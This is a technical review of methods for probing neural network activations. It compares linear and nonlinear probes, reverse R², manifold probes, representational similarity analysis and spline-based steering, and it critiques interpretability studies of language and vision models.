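Lutterbach and colleagues also fitted a flexible nonlinear readout to the errors of a nearly unpenalized linear probe. This is a good design because the nonlinear part only has to learn what the linear probe misses. The nonlinear readout removed a further 12% to 18% of the tuned probe's error. In a test planned in advance, the curvature that the probe meets did not predict where this improvement was largest for brightness, and the result for redshift was inconclusive. So even a real gap between linear and nonlinear probes may give little information about where a representation bends.

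### Cases with a large gap

If both probes are well fitted, a large gap between their R² values shows that the activations contain information that no weighted sum can fully recover. But a large gap can also arise because the linear probe is badly fitted.

In *Can LLMs Learn to Map the World from Local Descriptions?*, Xia, Chen and colleagues (2025) placed 1,024 points at random on a simulated map 100 kilometres across. They trained a small language model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, on sentences giving the distance and bearing between pairs of points, and later on descriptions of shortest routes. The training text contained no coordinates. They then compared an unpenalized linear probe with a neural-network probe with two hidden layers.

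| Target | Linear error | Nonlinear error | Linear R² | Nonlinear R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Location of a named point | 4.99 km | 1.18 km | 0.97–0.99 | 1.00 |
| Current position along a route | 18.68 km | 3.01 km | 0.68–0.69 | 0.99 |

For named points, overfitting could explain the whole gap between the linear and nonlinear probes. The linear probe had about 920 training points for activations with 896 dimensions. If the activations vary in all of those dimensions, the formula for unpenalized probes gives an expected squared error almost 40 times that of the best linear readout. The linear probe's squared error was only about 16 times the nonlinear probe's, so a well-regularized linear probe might have done as well as the nonlinear one.

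The gap for routes is harder to dismiss, because the probes trained on 20,000 routes. But those routes start and end at only 824 points, and the test routes end at points held out from training. An unpenalized probe could have fitted peculiarities of the 824 points that don't carry over to new ones. Xia and colleagues conclude that nonlinear probes are better suited to complex tasks. A ridge probe on the same activations would show how much of the difference comes from nonlinearity.

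In a third test, the probes predicted the distance between two points from their concatenated activations. The linear R² was 0.20 and the nonlinear R² was 1.00. A large gap is unavoidable here because distance is not a linear function of coordinates. If the activations were an exact linear function of the coordinates, a linear probe would have an R² of about zero, since moving a point east is as likely to increase its distance from a random second point as to reduce it. The score of 0.20 therefore suggests that the activations also contain nonlinear functions of position, such as distance from the centre of the map.

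The choice of scale can have a similar effect. Martel, Hennessy-Priest and Cho (2026), in *Probing Low-Level Acoustic Attribute Encoding in CLAP Audio Embeddings*, probed an audio network for a sound's average frequency in hertz and in semitones, a logarithmic scale. On filtered white noise, the linear R² was 0.97 for semitones and below −1 for hertz, while the best nonlinear probe scored 1.00 for both. They conclude that frequency in hertz generally lies on a curved manifold. But changing the units doesn't change the activations, so the manifold is the same for both targets.

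The score for hertz is also far too low for curvature to explain. The noise was centred on frequencies between 500 and 5,000 hertz, and over a tenfold range a logarithm predicts the raw value with an R² of 0.93. A linear probe that predicts semitones with an R² of 0.97 should therefore reach about 0.9 for hertz. Martel and colleagues trained their linear probes in small steps instead of solving for the best weights, and the probe for hertz probably hadn't finished learning. Their results for loudness on music recordings support this explanation. The linear R² was below −1 with 4,200 training examples and 0.89 with 210,000, although 4,200 would be plenty to solve for the best weights in 512 dimensions.

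A linear probe can guess a constant, which scores zero, so the best linear probe can't have a negative R². A negative score shows only that the fitted weights failed on the test data. Locatelli, Tonucci and colleagues (2026), in *Textual Supervision Enhances Geospatial Representations in Vision-Language Models*, draw too strong a conclusion when they take negative scores for the locations of photographs as a sign that no linear mapping exists.

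### How flexible should a probe be?

The objection to flexible probes is that they may compute the answer themselves. *Probing artificial neural networks* (2021) describes neuroscientists' version of this objection, "decoding from the retina". A powerful enough decoder could identify objects from signals in the retina, but that wouldn't mean the retina recognizes objects. Similarly, an unlimited probe can recover any information about the input that the network's activations retain. Its success shows that the information survived, but not that the network put it into a convenient form.

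For this reason, *How Do LLMs and VLMs Understand Viewpoint Rotation Without Vision?* (2026) uses linear probes in its main experiments, even though nonlinear ones were more accurate in preliminary tests. It reports that both kinds led to the same conclusions.

The case against relying only on linear probes is that they can miss information. Even Hewitt and Liang found that neural network probes were the most accurate at predicting grammatical links between words. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) describes a nonlinear probe that recovered sentence structure better than comparable linear probes in several languages. The network under study is also nonlinear, so its later layers may be able to use information that a linear probe can't recover. *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (2024) reports the argument that a probe should therefore resemble the network's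 architecture.

Nonlinear probes can also help diagnose why a linear probe fails. In *The Perception-Physics Paradox* (2026), linear probes on a vision network had much larger errors for the most intense examples. Two kinds of nonlinear probe had the same problem, so the limits of a linear readout were probably not the cause.

Both sides can point to results in *Information Routing in Atomistic Foundation Models* (Steier, 2026). Steier took activations from networks that predict molecular properties and removed everything that a linear function of each molecule's chemical composition could explain. A ridge probe for average atomic mass, which depends only on composition, then had an R² of about zero, but boosted decision trees still reached 0.68 to 0.95. Steier calls the trees' scores inflated and recommends using linear probes after such a removal.

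The trees, however, were recovering information that was still there, because removing a linear trace leaves any curved trace in place. If we remove from the half circle everything that a linear function of the angle explains, a linear probe for the angle scores zero, but a nonlinear probe can still recover the angle almost everywhere. The trees' result is therefore compatible with that of Steier's ridge probe, which correctly shows that the linear trace is gone.

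Steier draws a different conclusion from another result in the same study. Replacing ridge regression with a neural network raised one model's R² for the HOMO–LUMO gap, an electronic property, from 0.100 to 0.439. Steier reads this as evidence of rich geometric information in a nonlinear form. That may be right, but composition alone explains about 39% of the property's variance, so the neural network could be using the same leftover traces of composition as the trees.

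A gap between linear and nonlinear probes sometimes disappears when researchers choose a different target. Gurnee and Tegmark cite work on a network trained to play the board game Othello, where researchers first needed nonlinear probes to read whether each piece was black or white. Neel Nanda and colleagues later found that linear probes worked when the target was whether the piece belonged to the player about to move. Colour depends on both ownership and whose turn it is. If each is coded as +1 or −1, colour is their product, which a linear probe can't compute from the two separate features.

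Lee and Kondor (2026), in *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, propose a middle course that would allow such products. They consider families of probes. Each family must have a fixed number of adjustable weights, contain every weighted sum of its members, and stay the same when an affine map changes the activations' coordinates. They prove that the only such families are the polynomials up to a given degree. Linear probes are degree 1, and degree 2 adds products of pairs of entries.

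A full degree-2 probe on 4,096-dimensional activations would have about 8.4 million coefficients, so Lee and Kondor restrict the quadratic part to a few products of two weighted sums. On a task that required comparing two tokens, one such product improved a classification score by 17 to 20 points over linear probes. For a continuous quantity, a degree-2 probe would detect simple nonlinear relations while limiting how much the probe itself can compute. But without a penalty, the R² of a full degree-2 probe is affine invariant, like that of a linear probe, so it can't be used to measure distances or angles either.

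## How much of the activations the quantity accounts for

The reverse R², from the regression that predicts every entry of the activation from the quantity, measures how much of the activations the quantity explains. A probe's score doesn't measure this, whether the probe is linear or nonlinear. The reverse R² isn't affine invariant, so it contains some information about geometry.

The measure comes from neuroscience, where researchers usually judge an artificial network by how well its units predict the responses of neurons. In *Reverse Predictivity*, Muzellec and Kar (2025) also predicted the units from neurons in macaque monkeys and found that the two directions gave different results, whereas the results between one monkey and another were symmetric. Kutluozen and colleagues replaced the neurons with known properties of an image, such as the positions of people in it.

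### The ceiling set by the leading components

Write the activation as a part that is linear in the quantity plus a remainder:

h = (average of h) + a(y − average of y) + e

Here a is the encoding slope, and e is uncorrelated with y. Then

reverse R² = |a|²Var(y) / (|a|²Var(y) + total variance of e)

Everything that the regression explains lies along the single direction of a. The activations' variance in that direction is |a|²Var(y) plus whatever e adds there, so the explained variance can't exceed it. No direction has more variance than the first principal component. If λ₁, λ₂ and so on are the variances along the successive components (the eigenvalues of Σ), then

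reverse R² ≤ λ₁ / (λ₁ + λ₂ + … + λ_d)

Kutluozen and colleagues prove more generally that the joint reverse R² of r quantities can't exceed the share of the variance held by the first r principal components, because a linear function of r quantities varies in at most r dimensions.

This ceiling can be very low for a single quantity. Suppose a network linearly encodes 100 independent properties along 100 perpendicular directions, each with a variance of 1, and one of the properties is a date. A linear probe predicts the date with an R² of 1, but the date's reverse R² is 0.01, which is also the ceiling.

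Dividing the reverse R² by the ceiling gives a score of 1 here, but this ratio also depends on the other properties. If one of them had a variance of 10, the date's reverse R² would fall only slightly, to 0.009, while the ceiling would rise to 0.09. The ratio would fall from 1 to 0.1 even though the date was encoded the same way. Kutluozen and colleagues sensibly report both the ratio and the raw reverse R².

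This problem is severe in language models. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Delisle and Tan (2026) found that the first component holds 70% to 99.9% of the variance in the middle layers of ten models, because a few entries take enormous values at certain tokens. In Qwen-2.5-7B, the share is 99.9%, so the maximum reverse R² for one quantity is almost 1, but it is only about 0.001 for a quantity encoded outside the first component.

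Leaving out the first token of each text reduces the first component's share from 97% to 3% in Llama-3.1-8B, but in Qwen it is still 99.7%. For a model like Qwen, it makes more sense to remove the first component before calculating the reverse R². Delisle and Tan show that one method of reconstructing Qwen's activations explained 99.96% of the total variance but missed 33% of the variance outside the first component.

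Researchers also average the explained variance in different ways. *Bidirectional representational alignment between biological and artificial neural networks* (2026) calculates reverse explained variance for each unit and takes the mean, so a unit that hardly varies counts as much as one that varies a lot. The choice made little difference in DINOv3, where standardizing every entry changed the reverse R² from 0.181 to 0.175, but it could change the result completely in activations with a few enormous entries.

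### Spectral concentration

A quantity can explain little of the activations' total variance and still explain most of the variance in the leading principal components. To measure this, Kutluozen and colleagues project the activations onto the first m principal components, rescale each component to unit variance and recalculate the reverse R². The result is the share of a component's variance that the quantities explain, averaged over the m components. They call this average spectral concentration when m equals the number of quantities.

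For a single quantity, spectral concentration is its squared correlation with the first component. Because the components are uncorrelated, the squared correlations with all of them add up to the ordinary R² of an unpenalized probe. The probe's score is therefore the same whether the quantity correlates with the first component or the five-hundredth. The squared correlations can't sum to more than 1, so their average over m components can't exceed 1/m, and a low average when m is large isn't evidence against a linear encoding.

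### Same linear R², different reverse R²

In the simulation with two hidden coordinates, the linear probe's R² was 1.00 for all three kinds of network at a width of 1,024. The ceiling here is the share of variance in the first two components.

| Network | Reverse R² | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Trained, with weight decay | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Trained, without weight decay | 0.78 | 0.80 |
| Untrained | about 0.2 | 0.25 |

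Weight decay penalizes large weights during training. Kutluozen and colleagues suggest that it works much like a ridge penalty on the network's own readout, and so favours networks that give the coordinates high variance. But they applied it to all the network's weights, so it may also have suppressed unrelated variation directly.

Dividing the reverse R² by its ceiling removes most of the difference between the networks. The network trained without weight decay reaches 98% of its ceiling, and even the untrained network reaches about 80%. In both networks, the leading components mostly follow the two coordinates, but much of the variance lies in other components. The ratio is better for comparing the coordinates with other content, but the raw reverse R² better measures whether they dominate the activations.

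### Pretrained vision networks

On the drawn scenes, the linear probe's average R² of 0.88 came from DINOv3's class token, a vector that summarizes each image. The reverse R² for all 12 coordinates together was 0.18, compared with 0.02 for an untrained copy. Because the coordinates vary independently, their shares add up, so each accounts for about 1.5% of the vector's variance on average.

In the aquatic drawing style, which shows a dolphin and a turtle, the reverse R² was 0.21 and the ceiling was 0.61, so the coordinates accounted for about a third of the most variance that any 12 quantities could explain linearly. In the untrained copy, they accounted for a twentieth of it. Spectral concentration, averaged over both drawing styles, was 0.26 for the pretrained network and 0.03 for the untrained one. Training clearly moved the coordinates into higher-variance directions, but it didn't make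 them the main content of the activations.

This result is less impressive beside the raw pixels, which have a reverse R² of 0.17 and reach 42% of their ceiling, a larger fraction than DINOv3 does. An untrained ResNet-50 has a reverse R² of 0.22. The gap between the pretrained and untrained DINOv3 is therefore large partly because the untrained version loses so much of the information in the image.

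Larger versions of DINOv3 decode the coordinates better, but the coordinates account for less of their variance:

| DINOv3 version | Linear R² | Reverse R² | Fraction of ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small, 384 features | 0.86 | 0.26 | 0.38 |
| Base, 768 features | 0.91 | 0.19 | 0.31 |
| Large, 1,024 features | 0.91 | 0.17 | 0.26 |

The reverse R² probably falls because the larger networks represent more about an image besides the positions of its objects. Kutluozen and colleagues point out that this extra information is useful in a general-purpose encoder. If so, the fall does not indicate that the encoding of position has become worse or less linear.

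### Where untrained networks score higher

On the three benchmarks of single-object images, training *lowered* DINOv3's reverse R², although the pretrained network decoded the properties at least as well.

| Images | Reverse R², pretrained | Reverse R², untrained | Fraction of ceiling, pretrained | Fraction of ceiling, untrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| dSprites | 0.09 | 0.61 | 0.11 | 0.74 |
| 3D Shapes | 0.11 | 0.67 | 0.15 | 0.72 |
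| MPI3D | 0.19 | 0.40 | 0.53 | 0.42 |

These images are very simple, so size, position and colour account for much of the variation between them. On 3D Shapes, the raw pixels have a reverse R² of 0.84, so an untrained network whose activations stay close to the pixels will also score highly. The untrained networks' variance was also concentrated in very few dimensions. The participation ratio, (Σλ)²/Σλ², is a common measure of this and equals k when k components share the variance equally. It was between 1.9 and 3.8 for the untrained networks and between 4.4 and 19.8 for the pretrained ones.

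Kutluozen and colleagues use the term "linear world model" for activations that are a linear function of the chosen properties plus a small, uncorrelated remainder. By this definition, a high reverse R² is enough to establish a linear world model, because it determines the relative size of the remainder. Kutluozen and colleagues say that it isn't enough. An untrained version of CLIP, another vision network, has a reverse R² of 0.90 on 3D Shapes, so its remainder has only 11% as much variance as the linear part. A network can therefore meet the definition without having learned anything.

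The comparison can also reverse when researchers represent the properties with different numbers, because this changes which functions the regression can use to predict the same activations. Hue wraps around like an angle, so the main analysis represents each hue by its sine and cosine. With this representation, the pretrained DINOv3's reverse R² on 3D Shapes was 0.56 lower than the untrained network's, but it was 0.08 higher with a plain index for every property.

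### Transfer between conditions

In their remaining test, Kutluozen and colleagues checked whether a probe trained under one condition works under another. To test transfer between two drawing styles, one aquatic and one Western, they centred the activations within each style and used DINOv3's average over image patches instead of the class token. The pretrained network's correlation fell from 0.91 within a style to 0.65 across styles, and the untrained network's fell from 0.51 to 0.23.

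The gap between the networks was about 0.4 both times, as Kutluozen and colleagues emphasize, but their conclusion that what pretraining contributes does not depend on style is too strong. On the class token, even after they corrected the scale of the transferred predictions using half of the new style's images, R² was only 0.16 one way and 0.31 the other, compared with about 0.9 within a single style. The probe directions carry over in part, and considerably better than in the untrained DINOv3, where the corrected scores were 0.01 and 0.02.

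Not all other networks show this advantage. The average correlation across styles was 0.34 for the pretrained CLIP and 0.31 for an untrained one. For ResNet-50, it was 0.27 for the pretrained version and 0.46 for the untrained one.

Testing a probe on a condition it wasn't trained on is stricter than training and testing it on pooled conditions, as Yuchi and colleagues' probes for two number notations showed. But this only tests whether the same readout works in both conditions, which doesn't establish whether the encoding is straight. A probe that cancels noise can fail to transfer even when both conditions share a straight encoding, and a probe that reads height along a shared helix transfers perfectly even though a helix is curved.

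Training a probe on one range of the quantity and testing it on another gives more information about the shape of the representation. In *The Shape of Beliefs*, probes transferred only to nearby values on the curved manifold and did worse as the distance grew.

### What a low reverse R² rules out

A low reverse R² shows that the quantity does not linearly explain most of the variance in the activations, but its encoding may still be straight, as the example of the date among 100 properties shows. The quantity may also be just as important to the network as others that explain more of the variance. *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) describes a small network trained to classify two features of its input, one simple and one highly nonlinear. The network classified both perfectly on new inputs, yet in its last hidden layer the simple feature explained over 50% of the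 variance and the nonlinear one about 5%. Training the network on the nonlinear feature before the simple one narrowed the gap, so a feature's share of the variance depends partly on when the network learned it.

The share can also be small in language models. Zhao (2025), in *Probing Spectrum-Like Organization of States of Mind in Transformer Representation Spaces*, rated 636 sentences on a scale from despair to peace and fitted ridge probes to five models' representations. R² was between 0.63 and 0.79, but the probe directions accounted for only 1.6% to 4.8% of the representations' variance. The reverse R² can be much larger than these shares if the probe direction differs from the encoding direction.

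A faithful curved encoding can give an equally low value, as the helix does. Kutluozen and colleagues acknowledge this, and the low share of variance that Davies and colleagues found for numbers can be read in the same two ways. High values are more informative. If the reverse R² is 0.99, all the bends in the average activation together account for at most 1% of the variance.

### Fitting the averages with a line and then a spline

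To distinguish a small straight encoding from a curved one, researchers can average the activations over many inputs with the same value of the quantity, which removes most of the variation from unrelated properties. They can then predict the averages twice, first from a linear function of the quantity and then from a spline, a smooth curve made of short polynomial pieces that join at points called knots.

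The ten-turn helix and a version with random noise in place of the circular motion both have a linear R² of 1 and a reverse R² of about 0.08. Averaging the activations at each value of the quantity reduces the noisy version to a straight line but leaves the helix unchanged.

| Encoding | Reverse R² | Averages fitted with a line | Averages fitted with a spline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight, plus noise | 0.08 | 1 | 1 |
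| Helix with ten turns | 0.08 | 0.08 | 1 |
| Half circle | 0.83 | 0.83 | 1 |
| Straight, logarithmic spacing, 1 to 10 | 0.93 | 0.93 | 1 |

The spline's advantage on the half circle is 0.17, while the best nonlinear probe beats a linear one by 0.014. Predicting the activations is more sensitive because the fit has to reproduce the direction that the linear probe ignores. A gap can also come from uneven spacing, as in the logarithmic row, where the fitted spline still lies on a straight line.

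With real data, the line's R² will be well below 1 even for a straight encoding, because averaging never removes all the noise. For a quantity with a reverse R² of 0.015, like the average coordinate in DINOv3, a perfectly straight encoding would have an R² of only about 0.43 on averages over 50 images. A researcher should therefore compare the line's R² with the spline's, scoring both fits on averages from new inputs, preferably at values left out of the fit. Otherwise a flexible spline could get a high R² even on random vectors by passing through them.

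The spline also needs enough knots. With only five, it would fit the ten turns of the helix little better than a straight line would. Modell used 280 knots for 70 years of release dates and penalized bending, using the data to set the strength of the penalty.

Even a flexible spline can fit activations for numbers poorly, because a component that encodes whether a number is odd or even changes at every step. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, instead predicted activations for the numbers 0 to 99 from a linear term and waves with periods of 2, 5, 10 and 100. They then inserted the fitted activation into an addition problem with a different first number and measured how much the score of the intended answer rose. The real activation raised it by 8.34, the waves with the linear term by 7.21, the waves alone by 6.83 and a polynomial by 3.09. For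 this task, most of the useful information was in components that a straight line would not capture.

Averages also reflect anything else that changes with the quantity. In the network with only country features, the average activation changes with latitude because the mix of countries changes. Predicting the activations from several quantities at once can separate their contributions. *Tracking States or Tracking Cosets?* (2026) uses ridge regression to predict 256 activation entries from eight known quantities, and takes the coefficients for a count as that count's direction.

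*Deep Latents, Long Memory* explains why this differs from probing. If an activation encodes only a token, a probe can still partly read the hidden symbol that generated the token, because the two are correlated. When the regression includes both the token and the symbol, the symbol's coefficients are exactly zero. Similarly, adding country labels to a regression on latitude would give latitude a coefficient of zero in the country-only network. In a network with features for provinces, latitude's coefficient would still be nonzero, so the regression can rule out only the proxy features that the researcher includes.

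## Recovering the shape of the encoding

Fitting a line and a spline to average activations works only if many inputs share the same value of the quantity. In a dataset of places, few entries share the same coordinates, so there is little to average. Modell's Manifold Probe, published in May 2026, traces the curve or surface from individual activations instead. It searches for every function of the quantity that a linear probe can read, such as its square or logarithm, as well as the quantity itself.

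### Readable functions are projections of the curve

Modell assumes that the activation for an input with value y is

h = γ(y) + η

where γ(y) is the point on the representation manifold and η is the contribution of everything else in the input, which is independent of y. The average output of a linear probe at each value is then w·γ(y) plus a constant. As y runs through its range, this output traces the projection of the curve onto w. The linearly readable functions are these projections, though noise in η limits how accurately a probe can read each one.

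Projecting a straight line onto any direction gives the same function of y, apart from scale and offset. That function is y if the values are evenly spaced and log y if they are spaced logarithmically. Projecting the half circle gives linear combinations of two functions, sin φ and cos φ. None of these combinations equals the angle φ exactly, though sin φ comes close.

A curve that bends through d dimensions has d independent functions, and measured from its centre it equals

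γ(y) = u₁f₁(y) + u₂f₂(y) + … + u_d f_d(y)

Each function has a mean of zero and a variance of 1, and no two are correlated. The vector u_k gives the direction and distance that the activation moves as f_k changes. If two encodings have the same set of readable functions, a linear map turns one curve into the other. The set therefore fixes the shape apart from stretching and shearing, which the vectors u_k determine. The usual R² tests a single function, y.

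Harvey and colleagues found that several standard measures of similarity between two networks' activations also measure how similar the networks' best linear readouts are, averaged over many possible targets.

### Fitting the Manifold Probe

An ordinary ridge probe looks for weights that predict a fixed target. The Manifold Probe chooses the target too:

1. Find the function f, weights w and intercept b that minimize Σ(f(yᵢ) − w·hᵢ − b)² + λ_w‖w‖² + λ_f∫f″(y)²dy, where f must have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1.
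2. Repeat the search for further functions, each uncorrelated with all the earlier ones.
3. Regress the activations on each function to find its vector u_k.
4. Add up the products u_k f_k(y) to draw the curve.

Fixing the variance rules out the useless solution in which f is zero everywhere. The last penalty in step 1 discourages functions that bend sharply to follow noise. Modell alternates between two ridge regressions, one that fits the weights to the current function and one that fits the function to the probe's current output. He proves that this converges to the best solution under mild conditions. The method returns the functions in order of how well the probe predicts them, and Modell scores each by its R² on held-out data. Using held-out data matters even more than usual here, because fitting the function as well as the probe creates more ways to overfit.

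Given unlimited data from the half circle, with equal noise in both entries, the probe would find the sine first and then the cosine, with vectors of length 0.71 and 0.31. If the half circle were flattened to a tenth of its height and the noise in that entry shrank by the same factor, each function's R² would stay the same, but the cosine's vector would shrink to 0.03. Step 3 recovers these lengths and the angles between the vectors, which R² does not measure.

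The method needs many more examples than the activations have dimensions. Modell estimates that the largest current models might require tens of thousands of examples. For smaller datasets, he suggests first reducing the activations to their leading principal components. This could discard part of the curve, because a quantity may account for very little of the activations' variance (a low reverse R²).

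### Dates and places in Llama-2

Modell applied the probe to two of Gurnee and Tegmark's datasets, using 29,503 songs, films and books from one and 17,381 US places from the other, and trained it on half of each. The detailed results come from layer 16 of 32 in Llama-2-7B.

For release dates, the function a linear probe reads best is almost exactly the year, and its R² closely matches that of an ordinary ridge probe at every layer. Gurnee and Tegmark's result therefore holds as a finding about how well a linear probe can read the year. But a linear probe can also read other functions of the date. Modell took the top five functions and rotated them with Varimax, which looks for combinations that are close to zero over most of the range. The rotated functions approximately separate the decades from the 1950s to the 2010s, with test R² between 0.34 and 0.44.

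These scores are good evidence of a bend. The total R² of the five functions is 1.97, and rotation doesn't change it. If the year contributes about 0.79, as in Gurnee and Tegmark's results, the other four functions average about 0.29. On a straight, evenly spaced timeline, those four would all score zero.

The decades themselves are less informative, because five slow waves over a 70-year range can be rotated into bumps about 12 to 14 years wide whether or not the network treats decades as units. Linear separation isn't evidence of distinct categories either, since a straight line can separate any short arc of a half circle from the rest.

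For US places, a linear probe reads three functions of position much more accurately than all the others. This is evidence against a flat map, which would let the probe read only two that well. The best-read function also has a higher R² than latitude or longitude, but this is weaker evidence, because a flat map could produce the same result if the model encoded position along some diagonal more precisely than north-south or east-west position.

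When Modell rotated the top 32 functions for places, many of them singled out individual states. Some roughly state-sized patches would appear on any smooth surface, so the evidence for state features depends on how closely the patches follow state borders. The result fits Gurnee and Tegmark's conjecture that the model locates places by their nearest reference points at several scales. It doesn't show whether the model's regions have sharp edges, because the penalty on bending blurs any sudden step.

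### When the rest of the input interferes

Like average activations, the recovered curve reflects anything else that changes with the date. If films made up a larger share of the works from the 1990s than from the 1950s, that alone would bend the curve. Gurnee and Tegmark suspected such an imbalance. Fitting songs, films and books separately would show whether the curve keeps its shape.

Modell also assumes that the contributions of different properties add together. *The Shape of Beliefs* describes a case where they don't. It traces one curve as the mean of the numbers in the prompt varies and another as their standard deviation varies. Adding the displacements along the two curves did not reproduce the average activations for other combinations of mean and standard deviation.

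When properties interact like this, the average curve may not resemble the curve in any single context. Suppose the activations follow (y, y²) in half of the contexts and (y, −y²) in the other half. These average to (y, 0), a straight line, although the encoding is curved in every context. The methods below have the same problem wherever they average over contexts.

### Comparing distances with candidate shapes

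Neuroscientists often start from the distances between activations instead. In representational similarity analysis, a researcher averages the activations for each value, measures the distance between every pair of averages, and compares these distances with those expected for a candidate shape. Cacioli's evidence for compressed number scales comes from this method, and the follow-up on jumps at digit boundaries also uses it.

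The distances are not independent, because each value belongs to many pairs. A Mantel test accounts for this by shuffling the values instead of the distances and recomputing the match each time.

Most such comparisons use rank correlation, which can miss a large bend. On a half circle, the straight-line distance between two points always increases with the difference between their angles, so the pairs rank in the same order as on a straight line and the rank correlation is 1. Rank correlation is better at detecting uneven spacing. To detect the half circle, a researcher has to compare the distances themselves. If the radius is 1, the ends are 2 units apart in a straight line but 3.14 units apart along the arc.

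The result can also depend on the distance metric. A few entries with very large values can dominate Euclidean distance. Cosine distance ignores the lengths of the activations and depends on where the origin lies, so subtracting the mean from every activation changes it. Cacioli found more support for a logarithmic scale than a linear one with both metrics. In *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models*, Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley (2025) give a theoretical reason to use cosine similarity, arguing that it may encode distances within a concept through the shortest paths along the manifold.

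*Statistical inference on representational geometries* explains that noise also biases estimated distances upwards, and by different amounts for different pairs if some values have noisier measurements than others. For example, suppose a straight encoding accounts for 1.5% of the activations' variance, as the average coordinate does in DINOv3, and each average covers five unrelated contexts. Noise then adds about 13 times as much to the average squared distance as the encoding does.

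The remedy is to estimate the difference between two values twice, from independent sets of contexts, and take the dot product of the two estimates. The errors in the two estimates are unrelated, so they cancel on average. Cacioli's design reduces the problem in another way. Every number appeared in the same five sentences, so anything a sentence adds equally to all the numbers cancels in the differences.

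### Fitting the activations to a chosen shape

Tiblias, Bigoulaeva and colleagues (2025), in *Hypothesis-Driven Feature Manifold Analysis in LLMs via Supervised Multi-Dimensional Scaling*, combine candidate distances with a probe. They choose a formula for the distance between any two values, such as the chord between two points on a circle, and compute a set of ideal points with those distances. A ridge regression then maps the activations to the ideal points. The fit on held-out data is

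stress = Σ(predicted distance − ideal distance)² / Σ(ideal distance)²

and the candidate with the lowest stress wins. If the candidate is an evenly spaced straight line, the ideal points are just the values, and the method reduces to an ordinary linear probe.

The method therefore has the same limitation. The regression can stretch some directions and ignore others, so a helix would fit the straight-line candidate with zero stress. Low stress shows only that some linear projection of the activations has the candidate's shape. It is more informative when a curved candidate fits clearly better than the straight line, because the curve requires functions of the quantity that can't be read linearly from a straight encoding.

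Tiblias and colleagues tested seven shapes on questions about dates, times and durations. For events in the twentieth century, a half circle fitted best in all four of the instruction-tuned models they compared by repeated resampling. The margin was small. In Llama-3.1-8B, the half circle scored 2.07 and the straight line 1.91 on the negative logarithm of stress, where higher is better. For cities around the world, a sphere fitted better than a flat map and two other surfaces in three models. If Llama-2 also represents places on a sphere, that would help to explain Barenholtz's poor results for longitude in the Americas.

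Tiblias and colleagues acknowledge that the scores for different shapes are often close together. To separate the shapes, they resampled the data 500 times and treated the results as observations in a significance test. But the number of resamples is arbitrary, and enough of them can make even a tiny difference significant without adding any data, so the size of the gap between scores is a better guide. In a task with only two categories, six of the seven shapes had exactly the same score, because almost any shape can fit two clusters.

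Tiblias and colleagues' results for durations suggest logarithmic spacing, but they warn that this compression may be an artefact, because the durations in the prompts were also spaced roughly logarithmically.

### A separate probe for each value

A researcher can also choose several values within the range and train a probe for each. *The Shape of Beliefs* calls this family of probes a linear field probe. The study's classifier has a separate weight vector for each of nine means between 300 and 700, and was already 87% accurate on held-out activations at the first layer.

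The probes could be highly accurate even if the network encoded the means as nine unrelated clusters, so the researchers compared the probes' weight vectors. The vectors changed smoothly with the mean, and the vector for a mean of 350 could be approximated by interpolating between those for 300 and 400. Probes for unordered categories, such as cats, dogs and horses, would not show this pattern. A few directions accounted for most of the variation among the weight vectors, even though the manifold was strongly curved.

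However, a straight encoding can also produce a curved family of probes. The researchers left out the classifier's intercept, so some direction in the activations has to take its place. For example, if the encoding is h = (y + noise, 1), where the noise has a variance of 1, the best weights for recognizing the value μ are (μ, −μ²/2), which trace a parabola as μ changes. The nine classes are also almost perfectly separable, so many sets of weights would do about equally well, and the training procedure affects which set comes out.

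The probes' poor transfer to distant values, which the researchers also took as evidence of curvature, doesn't show curvature unless the dividing line is refitted for each pair of values. A probe trained to distinguish 300 from 350 has its dividing line between those two values, so even on a straight encoding it would put both 400 and 450 on the same side and be right only half the time. The plots of the activations and the steering experiments are better evidence.

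### Steering along a curve or a line

If an encoding is straight, moving an activation halfway from the average activation for one value to the average for another should give a typical activation for the value in between. In *The Shape of Beliefs*, moving activations along the straight path from 300 to 700 instead inflated the spread of the model's predictions. Moving them along a spline through the nine average activations shifted the predicted mean to 500 and kept the spread much closer to its original value of 100.

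The task itself doesn't force the encoding to bend. For a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the log-probability of the number k is

kμ/σ² − k²/(2σ²) + a term that is the same for every k

This is linear in μ. The model rescales its last-layer activations and then maps them linearly to log-probabilities, so a straight path through those activations could in principle have shifted the mean without changing the spread. The change in spread reflects how this particular model encodes the mean.

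Steering along the difference between the probe weights for 700 and 300 also pushed the predictions away from the intended distribution. Interpolating smoothly through the family of probes kept the spread steady, but only for means between about 300 and 500.

Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, made the same comparison on a larger scale. They asked Llama-3.1-8B questions such as which letter comes four letters after M, or how old Bob is if he is 5 years older than a 7-year-old. They averaged the layer 28 activations over all questions with the same answer and drew a spline through the averages. For each pair of answers, they replaced the model's activation with each of 50 points along the spline, or along the straight line, between the two averages.

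The deviation columns below measure how far the model's output probabilities differed from those it produces without intervention. The last two columns come from a reverse test that involved choosing a smooth path of output probabilities and searching for activations that would produce it. One column gives the R² for how closely those activations followed the original spline, and the other gives the R² for how closely a straight line did.

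| Answers | Deviation, spline | Deviation, straight line | Match to spline, reverse search | Match to spline, straight line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.34 | 0.93 | 0.77 | 0.42 |
| Months | 0.36 | 1.09 | 0.75 | 0.32 |
| Letters | 2.42 | 6.95 | 0.78 | 0.23 |
| Ages | 5.21 | 13.49 | 0.47 | 0.24 |

On average, the deviation was about 2.8 times lower along the spline than along the straight path. On the straight path, probability often jumped between distant answers, skipping those in between, and unrelated tokens sometimes became more likely than any single answer.

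This is strong evidence that the straight path leaves the model's normal activations. The evidence for a smooth curve is weaker, because the spline passes through or near the average activation for every intermediate answer, and those averages should produce fairly normal outputs whether or not they lie on a smooth curve. A path through a hundred unrelated clusters in numerical order would have the same advantage. The result in *The Shape of Beliefs* has this weakness too, since the average for a mean of 500 was one of the nine points that defined the spline. A stricter test would leave out every other age when drawing the spline and check whether the missing ages still appear at the right places along it.

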